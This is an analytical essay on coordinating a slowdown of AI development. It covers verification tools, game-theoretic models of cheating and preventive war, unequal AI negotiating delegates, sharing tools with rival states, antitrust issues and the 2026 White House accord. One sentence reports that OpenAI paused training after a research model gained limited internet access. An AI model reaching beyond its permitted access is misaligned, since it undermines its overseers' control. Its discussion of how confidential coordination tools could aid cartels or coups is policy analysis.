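Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other policy guarantees society a better result when the regulator can't be sure what the developer knows or wants. Roughly, an overeager developer will go up to the cap, where the regulator would have gone anyway. A developer that goes slower probably knows something that makes waiting worthwhile. Since the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, waiting is good for society too.

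The adaptive cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. This is useful for AI because governments find it hard to bind their successors. A fixed ban might lose support as soon as the technology began to look safe, whereas an adaptive cap would already allow for that.

The guarantee still holds in the extension described earlier, in which a harmful technology can become safe over time, but more slowly once it has spread. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of becoming safe each month while it is small, but only a 4% chance once it is widespread. After a year, the chance that it has become safe is 72% if it stayed small and 39% if it spread at the start.

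The model has one developer and one regulator, who can see how far the developer has gone and punish it for going too far. The United States and China have no regulator above them, so each would need a way to check the other's progress. The theory therefore supports a speed limit but takes for granted the verification tools that an international limit would need.

### Whether crude tools can buy time

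An agreement to slow AI needs verification tools, but those tools may not be ready in time unless an agreement has already slowed AI. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development partly because alignment and security work needs time to keep up with capabilities. The pause Buterin proposes has the same problem, since manufacturers would take several years to design the chips it requires and replace existing ones.

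Some of the work avoids this circular problem because it doesn't depend on an agreement. Engineers can test equipment and lawyers can draft inspection rules while AI development continues at full speed. In the timing model, this preparation is enough by itself as long as AI progresses at less than 1.6 times the expected pace.

If AI moves faster, a crude tool might delay the danger until a better tool is ready. In the double-pace case with preparation, the danger appears in month 15 and the good tool is ready in month 18. If inspectors with simple equipment could support a modest agreement from month 9, and the agreement halved the pace of AI, the remaining six months of progress towards the danger would take 12. The danger would then appear in month 21, three months after the good tool.

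Crude tools can't easily make up for a lack of preparation. Without preparation, the good tool is not ready until month 33, so the agreement would have to spread six months of AI progress over more than 24 months. Governments would have to rely on crude checks to hold AI to less than a quarter of its previous pace for that whole period.

Inspectors, cameras and satellites are the obvious candidates for tools that could be ready in time, since they could be in use soon after governments allow them. They are best at confirming that a data centre has shut down, so they suit a short, expensive pause but not years of limited AI development. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could help to verify a slowdown among companies in one country, though such a slowdown would not slow developers elsewhere.

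Forethought makes a similar case for building early versions of other tools. It thinks improving basic AI arbitrators could help builders solve the harder problems, and suggests starting with disputes that are entirely online, where nobody has to establish what happened in the physical world. Early confidential monitoring tools might check whether a company in a lawsuit has wrongly withheld documents, or whether a product's suppliers meet ethical standards.

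This experience would carry over only in part. A tool used to settle thousands of commercial disputes would have a track record and perhaps some legal precedents, but it would not have been tested against an intelligence agency. A crude tool could also do damage. If it missed a violation, the other side might relax when it should not, and if it failed publicly, governments might reject a better version later.

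Matching each agreement to the quality of the available checks would be safer. In the cheating game used for verification, the required chance of detection is 33% when a secret lead is worth 4 and 78% when it is worth 10, so a tool that catches 40% of cheats is good enough only in the first case. Crude tools therefore suit limited agreements in which nobody could gain much by cheating, such as a three-month delay to one kind of training. Governments could extend the agreement as the tools improved.

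Such agreements will get harder to support if AI progress keeps accelerating, because a rival could gain more from three months of secret work. The crude tools available now would be most useful if governments tried them soon.

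## Uneven access among rival states

A coordination tool can be ready in time but reach only one of two rival states. How much harm this does depends on whether both states must use the tool for it to work.

Verification tools and neutral mediators need both states to use them. A government won't sign an agreement that only its rival can check, and a mediator needs a party on each side. If only one state has good tools of this kind, the two will probably miss an agreement that both wanted. A government can use forecasting systems, negotiation delegates and tools for strategic analysis alone and in secret, so when only one state has good ones, the other can end up worse off than if nobody had built them.

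Some tools fall in between. A state can use a spy satellite to verify an arms agreement without anyone's permission, and two states could run a forecaster together.

### Unequal detection

In the cheating game used earlier for verification, each side gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 4 if it cheats without being caught. Suppose State A detects cheating with probability 0.6, but State B detects it with probability 0.1. B would get 4 − 3 × 0.6 = 2.2 from cheating, which is less than the 3 it gets from restraint, so it has good reason to keep its promise. A would get 4 − 3 × 0.1 = 3.7, so it does better by cheating. B can do the same calculation, so it doesn't trust A, and both race and get 1.

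A's good tool has gained it nothing. Raising A's chance of catching B cheating to 0.9 wouldn't help either, because B would still be too unlikely to catch A for the deal to work. The deal depends on the worse-equipped verifier, so A has a reason to share its tool. If sharing raised B's chance of catching A to one third, A would get 3 instead of 1, so sharing would be worthwhile even if it exposed secrets worth almost 2.

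A would not have to share its best version, since a one-third chance of detection is enough. B might learn from the shared tool how to evade A's own, but the deal would still hold as long as A's chance of detecting violations stayed above one third. A could also let B's inspectors see more than A's inspectors see in return, which would mean giving up secrets rather than technology.

B's weak tool also limits which agreements the two states can make. If a secret lead is worth *v*, a chance of detection *d* is high enough to deter cheating when *v*(1 − *d*) + *d* ≤ 3. A's tool could support agreements in which a secret lead is worth up to 6. B's could support them only up to about 3.2, so the two states could agree only on limits that they would have little reason to break.

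The argument for sharing is weaker if A expects to win the race. Suppose racing is worth 2.5 to A instead of 1. A then gains only 0.5 from a deal. It also loses less if it is caught cheating, so B needs at least a two-thirds chance of detecting cheating to hold A to its promise. A state that is far ahead therefore needs the closest monitoring but has the least reason to help others monitor it. Sharing makes most sense for a leader that is only slightly ahead, or one that fears the race itself.

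### Bargaining power and preventive war

A tool that only one state has can shift bargaining power. Suppose two states have 100 to divide. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it all, and each loses 10 whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth 40 on average to each state, and any split that gives the first state between 40 and 60 is at least as good for both. If the first state had a better negotiation delegate, it might raise its share from 50 to 60. The other state would lose 10 but would still have no reason to fight, because its remaining 40 is as much as it could expect from fighting.

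Better strategic analysis could do more damage by helping the first state win. If that state's chance of winning rose to 0.7, it could refuse anything below 60 and might get as much as 80.

This difference matters for preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to grow weaker. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, published in 1995, models two states that divide something again in every period. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. Each period counts for *δ* times as much as the one before, a war costs the declining state *c*, and the winner keeps everything afterwards. Attacking now is better for the declining state if

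*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *p*₁ is 0.5 and *c* is 2, meaning that the losses from war equal the value of the whole disputed prize over two periods. The right-hand side is then 0.02, and attacking is the better choice once *p*₂ is above about 0.58. Peace therefore survives a rise from 0.5 to 0.55, but a rise to 0.6 leads to war even if the rising state concedes everything in the first period to avoid it.

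If the rising state's chance of winning doesn't change, the left-hand side is negative and the condition can't hold. So in this model, the fact that a rival has a better negotiator is never a good enough reason to attack. Forecasting and strategic analysis are more dangerous, to the extent that they help states win wars.

Tools for shared knowledge would not remove this motive, because both states in the model already agree on who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a future attack, and a more accurate forecast might only convince it that the decline is real.

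Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism operates when states bargain over something that will affect their later bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Talks about access to AI chips and models could be similar, since a state that accepts a worse position in AI today may have to accept worse terms on other matters later. The danger can also begin before anyone has the new technology. In Bas and Coe's model (*Arms Diffusion and War*, 2011), the prospect that a technology will shift the balance of power can be enough to cause a war.

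Writers disagree about how likely this is with AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue for a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt it: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not end a rival's AI programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

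Both sides of this disagreement are discussing a lead in AI as a whole. A forecasting system alone is unlikely to raise a state's chance of winning a war by eight percentage points, so it would probably matter only as part of a larger lead. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that this preventive motive caused the war by itself.

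The rising state can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. In the example, sharing enough to bring *p*₂ down from 0.6 to 0.55 would remove the reason to attack. A promise not to exploit the lead might also help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that the United States would struggle to make such a promise credible if its rivals were sure it would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If they were less certain, which the paper considers more realistic, the promise could keep them from becoming fearful enough to attack.

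### When one side knows more

Better information can also prevent a war, even if only one side has it. In the earlier bargaining example, two sides that each put their chance of winning at 0.7 could not reach a deal, because their estimates had to add up to 1.2 or less. If one side gets a good forecaster and lowers its estimate to 0.5 while the other stays at 0.7, the total falls to 1.2 and a deal becomes possible.

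Spy satellites provide some historical support. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied reconnaissance satellites and military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they argue that satellites make surprise attacks harder and appear to have made the world more peaceful. The satellites' effect is hard to isolate because states that had them also tended to be rich, and several had nuclear weapons. Both sides in the Cold War also ended up with satellites, and Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, describes how these gave each superpower unprecedented knowledge of the other.

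But a forecasting tool can also show a state that it is stronger than it thought. Suppose the two states estimate their own chances of winning at 0.5 and 0.6, so a deal is possible. The first state's new tool then shows that its chance is 0.7. That state now demands more, the estimates add up to 1.3, and there is no deal unless it can convince its rival that the tool is right.

Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Japan's intelligence service was far superior, and its army's chief of staff estimated an even chance of victory if Japan attacked immediately. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise. Japan would probably have accepted a compromise, but it couldn't correct Russia's mistake. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win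 would have made the plan less likely to work.

One-sided information helps most when the overconfident side gets it. Russia needed better intelligence in 1904 much more than Japan did, but an overconfident government may see little need for a new forecaster. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so it could make misjudgments of a rival's strength more common. If a state kept a powerful forecaster secret, its strength would be even harder to judge.

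### Contests between stronger and weaker negotiators

In experiments with small markets and simulated business deals, AI delegates running on stronger models usually get better terms. No experiment has tested unequal delegates in a real negotiation between states.

The office market described earlier included a secret comparison of two AI models. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants with Opus made about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

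*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine older models at haggling over real products such as cars and electronics. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect, and every round of delay reduced the value of the deal. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 negotiated with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 35.2% of the joint gain when GPT-5-mini was the buyer and 52.3% when GPT-5.2 was.

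| Experiment | Size of the gap | Did the losers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12 | Mostly not |
| Zhu and colleagues | With the weakest model buying, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points | Not tested |
| Liang and Xu | Swapping the two models' roles moved about 17% of the joint gain | Not tested |

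Anthropic's participants gave almost identical fairness ratings to deals made by Opus (4.05) and Haiku (4.06), where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. These people had seen their results from all four markets, but a government would see only the treaty it signed. It might therefore find a weak delegate even harder to detect, although it would have experts to examine the terms.

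In Liang and Xu's tests, every pairing of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini reached agreement, though the gap between the models changed who gained. Before counting delay, the two sides' joint gain was about as large as when both used the same model. This fits the bargaining example, in which a better delegate takes more but leaves the other side no worse off than if it had fought.

That protection fails if the weaker side doesn't recognise a bad deal. The least capable group of models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, even though their instructions forbade it. The most capable models never did so when each negotiated with a copy of itself, and only three of their 1,440 negotiations with one another ended in such a contract. Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers exceeded their budgets and some sellers accepted less than the goods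 had cost. An automatic check that compares each deal with the value of walking away could prevent many of these mistakes, and it would be much cheaper to supply than a first-rate delegate. It would be less reliable for a treaty, because a government can only estimate what walking away would bring.

An agent's advantage can come from its instructions as well as its model. When Liang and Xu paired the best models from different companies, general ability didn't determine which did better. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer. How patient the agents were told to be mattered more than which model they used. In the GPT pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was patient to 67% when the buyer was. A state with a slightly weaker model might recover some of its losses with better instructions, though a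 more aggressive tone may not be enough. Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once it accounted for higher asking prices.

Some agents also fail to use an advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't use that knowledge to get better terms. When only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer gained and the seller did slightly worse. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents mostly ignored information that one side had better alternatives or more time. That study included small models that are now old, so its results may not apply to the best delegates of late 2026.

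*TradeWar* (2026), which simulates trade negotiations between AI agents, is closer to diplomacy. It is a simplified test that makes no predictions about real talks, but it warns that methods for more persuasive or adaptive bargaining could be misused in them.

### "Agentic Inequality"

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, October 2025) explains why giving everyone an agent might not make access equal. It identifies three kinds of gap:

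- **Availability** is whether someone can use an agent at all.
- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other software and data, and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run at once.

These gaps can compound, since a large team of excellent agents can do far more than one mediocre agent. Skilled users also get much better results than others from the same agent.

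Sharp and colleagues write mainly about people and companies, but their categories also apply to states. Suppose two governments have the same forecasting system, but one has enough computing power to explore 10,000 scenarios before a summit and the other has enough for only 100. The system's availability and quality are the same for both, but the first government is more likely to find a weakness in the other's position. A better model would not close this gap unless the second government also got more computing power.

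The paper also argues that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act for their users and compete directly with other people's agents. Falling costs may make "good enough" agents widely available, which would help a small state translate documents or understand a draft treaty. In a negotiation, however, the result also depends on the other side's agent, so an agent that was good enough last year may do badly against this year's best.

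### Sharing tools with a rival

80,000 Hours expects the most powerful actors to get better technology by default, and thinks spreading decision-making tools more widely may take dedicated effort. Every way of sharing these tools gives away some capability, but the amount varies greatly. A verification tool can give away little because it can have a simple design and give narrow answers, while a good AI delegate may contain one of its owner's best models.

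**Open release** means publishing the tool for anyone to use. Publishing the design of a device that copies network traffic gives away little, because both sides would have to inspect it anyway, although cheats could also study it for weaknesses. Publishing the weights of an advanced delegate would give its full ability to every state and criminal group, and nobody could undo the release. Sharp and colleagues add that users of open weights still need computing power and expertise. A service run by its owner is easier to use but makes users dependent on the owner. A government that relied on a rival's service could lose access in a crisis, and the rival might see its questions.

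Under **joint development**, engineers from both states would build a tool together. Each side would understand it well enough to trust it, but would also learn how to fool it and might pick up techniques useful for other AI systems. The states could limit the spread of these techniques by building only a narrow tool together and keeping their most capable models out of the project.

Separate verification tools would avoid some of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would support each country's own efforts to check compliance. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American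 lead in AI. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. But separate tools bring back the problem of unequal detection, so the better-equipped side might still have to help the other.

**Neutral hosting** would keep the tool in a neutral data centre like the one proposed for verification, so each state would receive answers but not the model itself. This arrangement particularly suits a mediator. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an AI system that owes duties to both parties and never bargains for either, so its weaknesses at bargaining matter less than its ability to learn what each side wants and combine their interests.

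Unequal delegates could still be a problem, because a party can sometimes gain by lying to a mediator. Forethought hopes to design mediators so that parties find it hard to tell when lying would help them, but a stronger delegate might be better at telling. The host could offer both sides copies of the same delegate, though each government would have to trust the host with its secrets.

**Staged sharing** would start with basic tools and add better ones as both sides kept their promises. It risks the least at each step. In the detection game, A could raise B's chance of detection from 0.1 to one third while keeping its best equipment to itself. B would still have to trust A to provide the later tools after A got what it wanted from the earlier stages. Each stage should therefore support a limited agreement that is worthwhile even if nothing follows. B could then leave if the sharing stopped,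 without having relied on a tool it never received.

### The dispute over distillation

American and Chinese companies are already in conflict over access to AI models. American developers have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models, which means using the outputs of a stronger model to train another.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. If distillation works well, a lead in one-sided tools may not last long, because a rival can copy some of the tools' abilities without seeing the weights. A shorter lead would weaken the motive for preventive war, but the risk of copying would also make the leader more reluctant to offer its rival any access.

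The dispute also shows that an AI tool can leak capability even when a neutral party hosts it. A hosted delegate that wrote 1,000 strategy papers of 5,000 words each would give its users five million words to train a copy on. An AI auditor that gave ten yes-or-no answers would reveal almost nothing about how to build another auditor. Governments that deeply distrust each other could therefore share some verification tools at fairly low risk, but sharing a delegate would raise the same objections as distillation.

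## Uneven access among AI developers and small groups

A few companies build the most capable AI models, so they will probably have the best coordination tools before any government does. These tools could also help small groups form a cartel or plan a coup, because they offer the same secrecy that helps rivals negotiate honest deals.

### Developers as suppliers and parties

An AI company could have unusual influence over an agreement to slow AI development. It would be a party to the agreement, it might supply the AI that negotiates or monitors it, and it could use that AI before anyone else.

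Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google want an AI mediator to help them agree on a limit on training. The mediator needs a capable model, and the best ones belong to companies like these. Whichever company supplied the model would know its weaknesses better than the other two, and might have trained it, even by accident, to favour its own approach to safety. The companies could use a model with public weights instead, but it would probably be less capable. They could also run one mediator each and consider only proposals that all three supported, but a biased mediator could then block any deal its owner disliked.

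Early access matters outside such agreements too. A developer could use a much better negotiating delegate for four months before releasing it, including on contracts with chipmakers, cloud providers and large customers. In Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice they were getting worse deals, and a developer's business partners might not notice either. The developer also decides how much computing power its own agents get. Forethought warns that negotiation and arbitration tools may need a lot of it, so by default they could help wealthy actors most.

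Competition between suppliers limits these advantages, since customers could leave a company they caught biasing its mediator. But that protection would weaken if the suppliers made deals with each other.

### How the tools could shift power

Forethought names three serious harms that coordination tools could cause. The tools could help AI companies collude against the rest of society, or help a small group plot a coup. People could also become more selfish and criminal as automated systems replace social ways of cooperating that reward good behaviour.

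A builder who cheats one customer may now lose others, because people ask around before they hire someone. If an AI arbitrator held the payment and released it only for good work, customers would have less reason to care how the builder had treated anyone else. Each arbitrated deal would be safer, but the builder would have less reason to behave well in deals without an arbitrator.

Forethought also describes three ways the tools could change who has power. The simplest is that some people get a tool earlier or in a better version, as AI developers would.

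A tool could also remove an obstacle that holds back one group more than another. Small cliques with clear interests already find it fairly easy to act together. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk, while 1,000 people form 499,500. A tool that quickly summarised everyone's views could therefore help a large public more than a clique. A tool for making secret deals would probably help the clique more, because fear of exposure is one of the main things holding conspirators back.

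Finally, individuals and small groups could gain power relative to organisations, ideologies and states. A plot that needs many helpers is hard to keep secret. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), the plot has a 36% chance of staying secret. If AI agents did the work of 16 of them, that chance would rise to 81%.

Forethought doesn't claim to know whether such shifts would be good or bad overall. The answer depends partly on who ought to hold power and on whether states are better than whatever might weaken them.

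### Why confidentiality helps conspirators too

The cheating game used earlier to analyze verification applies to a price-fixing cartel just as well as to an agreement to slow AI. With the same payoffs, a cartel holds when each company has at least a one-third chance of catching the other secretly cutting its prices. An AI auditor that confidentially checked both companies' invoices could make detection that likely. This would remove the distrust between the companies that currently benefits their customers.

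Confidentiality also helps people find partners. Forethought sketches a tool called background networking, in which AI helpers learn what people want and privately search for others with compatible goals. This could connect potential business partners or neighbours with a shared complaint, but also people looking for others to join a plot.

Suppose a general needs four officers to join a coup, and only one officer in five would agree. The general might have to approach 20 officers, 16 of whom would refuse. If each of the 16 had a 30% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none did would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. A confidential matching system could introduce the general only to the four officers who already wanted a coup, without the other 16 ever hearing of it.

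Honest deals benefit in the same way. Two AI developers might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but neither may want to say so first and look weak. A mediator could ask both in private and reveal their answers only if both said yes.

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the agreement itself must stay secret or only the data it covers. A treaty monitor has to keep laboratory records secret, but everyone can know which countries are involved and what questions the auditor will answer. A cartel or a coup needs the agreement itself to stay secret. A company that ran a confidential auditor could therefore publish the parties and the questions in every case.

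Price-fixers could avoid this rule by running their own copy of an open model. The rule could also expose people organising against a dictatorship, who may need secrecy as much as plotters do. Forethought notes that tyrants have long tried to limit people's ability to network. It suggests filtering who can see which information, so that neither surveillance nor collusion becomes too easy, but says it isn't sure how best to handle the trade-off.

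### When a joint slowdown becomes collusion

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less than they otherwise would. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place on 12 September. That day, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs also cite July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement as an early sign of coordination.

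They object to rivals agreeing on "collective restraint", which they argue would slow progress and make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

The evidence described in Huamani is all public, and public approval of an essay is far from an agreement with specific terms. But an effective slowdown agreement would need definite limits, a way to detect cheating and some penalty for it, as a working cartel does. The better the companies' verification tools, the more their agreement would look like the one the plaintiffs allege.

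Rivals who inspect each other's work may learn about products and prices, which makes ordinary collusion easier. Coordination tools could ease this legal worry, since a confidential auditor could tell each company only whether the other was complying. The main complaint would remain, which is that the companies agreed to slow down at all.

Amodei foresaw the difficulty and, in the September essay, asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

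The companies' request may also have grown. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Moat-digging means protecting established companies from new competitors. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), two critics outside government, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks.

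These suspicions are reasonable even if the companies are sincere. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. If every company slowed equally, the leader could keep its position at lower cost. That is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the terms of a slowdown alone, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of competition experts how the law should treat an agreement between companies to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the competition agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it expects to challenge a company's plan.

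One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. The second expert doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. If they don't, a joint slowdown would be hard to defend however much it reduced the risk. The panel was small and the Chamber quoted its members anonymously, so their answers reflect the views of some specialists and don't establish how a court would rule.

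Companies may still have more freedom to work together on safety than they fear. In Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an antitrust lawyer argues that several existing legal routes already allow joint safety work, with different degrees of protection. The antitrust agencies are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

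On the experts' reasoning, sharing a test for dangerous capabilities should be much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. An agreement to limit training, the kind supporters of pacing most want, would also be hard to defend. A law setting the limit would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal.

### What six companies agreed with the White House

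The companies signed their accord with the White House on 29 September, though it is sometimes dated to December. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

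On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for the controls, audits and board oversight that the accord promised. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now committed to do:

| What each company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
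| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that he also said the companies would be "policing each other". But under the published deadlines, each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, so none of them gains a way to check a rival.

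The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which probably makes it much safer under competition law than a joint slowdown. The FTC's Ferguson, who had doubted the companies' motives in September, is now a vice chair of the task force. His involvement may help the companies learn what the agency will tolerate, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing.

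The audits could still be useful groundwork, because auditors will need access, methods and staff that a later agreement on pace would also need. Independence will be the main difficulty, since an auditor has some reason to avoid upsetting a company that chose it and can replace it.

A company can pause development without any agreement or joint tool. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman told CNBC on 29 September that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The subscribers suing the company say they do not object to individual decisions of this kind.

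OpenAI paused for 11 days in response to a failure in its own security, which it had its own reasons to fix. A company that stopped for a year to reduce a danger shared by everyone would lose far more ground to its rivals. The pause is good evidence that companies can act alone on urgent internal problems, but it does little to show that they could manage a long slowdown without some way to check each other.

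### Forethought's defence-favoured designs

In choosing which coordination tools to speed up, Forethought looks for defence-favoured designs, which should help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm. It singles out transparent facilitation and widely deployed "charter tech" as having low potential for misuse.

Charter tech is software that reads an institution's rules and works out how people could exploit them. Suppose a five-member emergency committee can meet with three members present and decides by majority. Two members could make a decision for the whole organisation. If everyone on the committee learns this, they can raise the quorum, but if only two members learn it, they can wait until two of the others are away. Forethought warns that this kind of analysis could help someone take over a company or plan a coup if only a few people had it.

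| Design | Main benefit | Main danger | Forethought's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent facilitation | Large groups reach decisions | Participants lie or manipulate the AI | Low potential for misuse |
| Charter tech that everyone has | People repair weak rules | Someone exploits a flaw before others fix it | Low potential for misuse |
| Charter tech that few people have | Its owners understand the rules better | Takeovers and coups | Could cause harm |
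| Background networking | People find partners | Surveillance if open, collusion if private | Unresolved trade-off |
| Confidential monitoring | Rivals can check a deal | Secret deals become easier to enforce | Valuable, but could empower bad actors |

Forethought argues that these tools are worth working on despite the dangers, because the benefits could be very large and people could use the tools to organise against their misuse. It also thinks someone will almost certainly build them eventually, so careful builders can influence which versions arrive first and how widely they spread.

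The last reason is weaker for confidential monitoring than for the other tools. Commercial demand for monitoring is limited, so without extra funding it might arrive much later. A charity that speeds it up would then be responsible for more of both the harm and the benefit.

Selecting only safe designs also leaves out some of the tools most needed in the AI race. Transparent facilitation helps when a group wants a decision its members can accept, but rival developers won't discuss their training secrets in an open forum. Confidential monitoring could let them make a deal, but it is among the tools that Forethought worries about most. Parts of a safe tool can also be reused in a dangerous one. For example, a secure delegate that represents someone in a public consultation could also represent a company in a cartel.

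Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are best and hasn't seen "convincing analysis on this from others either". Its classification is a reasonable starting point, but nobody appears to have tested it by measuring how much each design helps honest and dishonest groups. Researchers could give both kinds of group the same tool in a simulated market or government and see which gains more.

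### How rare malicious actors need to be

80,000 Hours is less worried about misuse because it thinks few people have malicious intentions. That may be true, but a tool that reaches many people can be dangerous even if very few of them misuse it.

Suppose a million groups use a confidential coordination tool, and ten of them are plotting to seize power. If the tool raises each plot's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to almost 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the rarity of plotters isn't enough to make the tool safe. The risk also depends on how much the tool helps them and how much damage one success would do.

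Plotters may also be more common among the tool's users than in the general population, because they have an unusually strong reason to want secrecy. But investigators and loyal officials could use coordination tools to expose plots. If they cut each plot's chance of success to 0.2%, the overall chance would fall to about 2%, which is still twice the original figure.

The reply from 80,000 Hours is therefore strongest for tools such as fact-checkers, where one misuse does limited damage, and weakest for confidential tools that could help someone seize power. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, even one agreement they made for profit, without malice, could harm hundreds of millions of customers.

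### Tools that spread power

Buterin's d/acc programme is stricter, requiring tools to work without anyone having to trust the people who run them. A mediator that one frontier developer owns and hosts would fail this test. The White House accord also largely fails it, because it relies on companies to choose good auditors and act on the auditors' findings. A slowdown that the leading companies negotiated and monitored among themselves would fail too, even if it made everyone safer, because outsiders would have no way to check or change it.

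But giving everyone a tool doesn't guarantee a safe result. A free matching system that nobody could monitor would spread power widely but still help the general find four officers. Buterin wants tools to favour both defence and decentralisation, but these aims can conflict when the tools are confidential. Wide access works much better for charter tech, because people can repair a flaw in their rules once they know about it.

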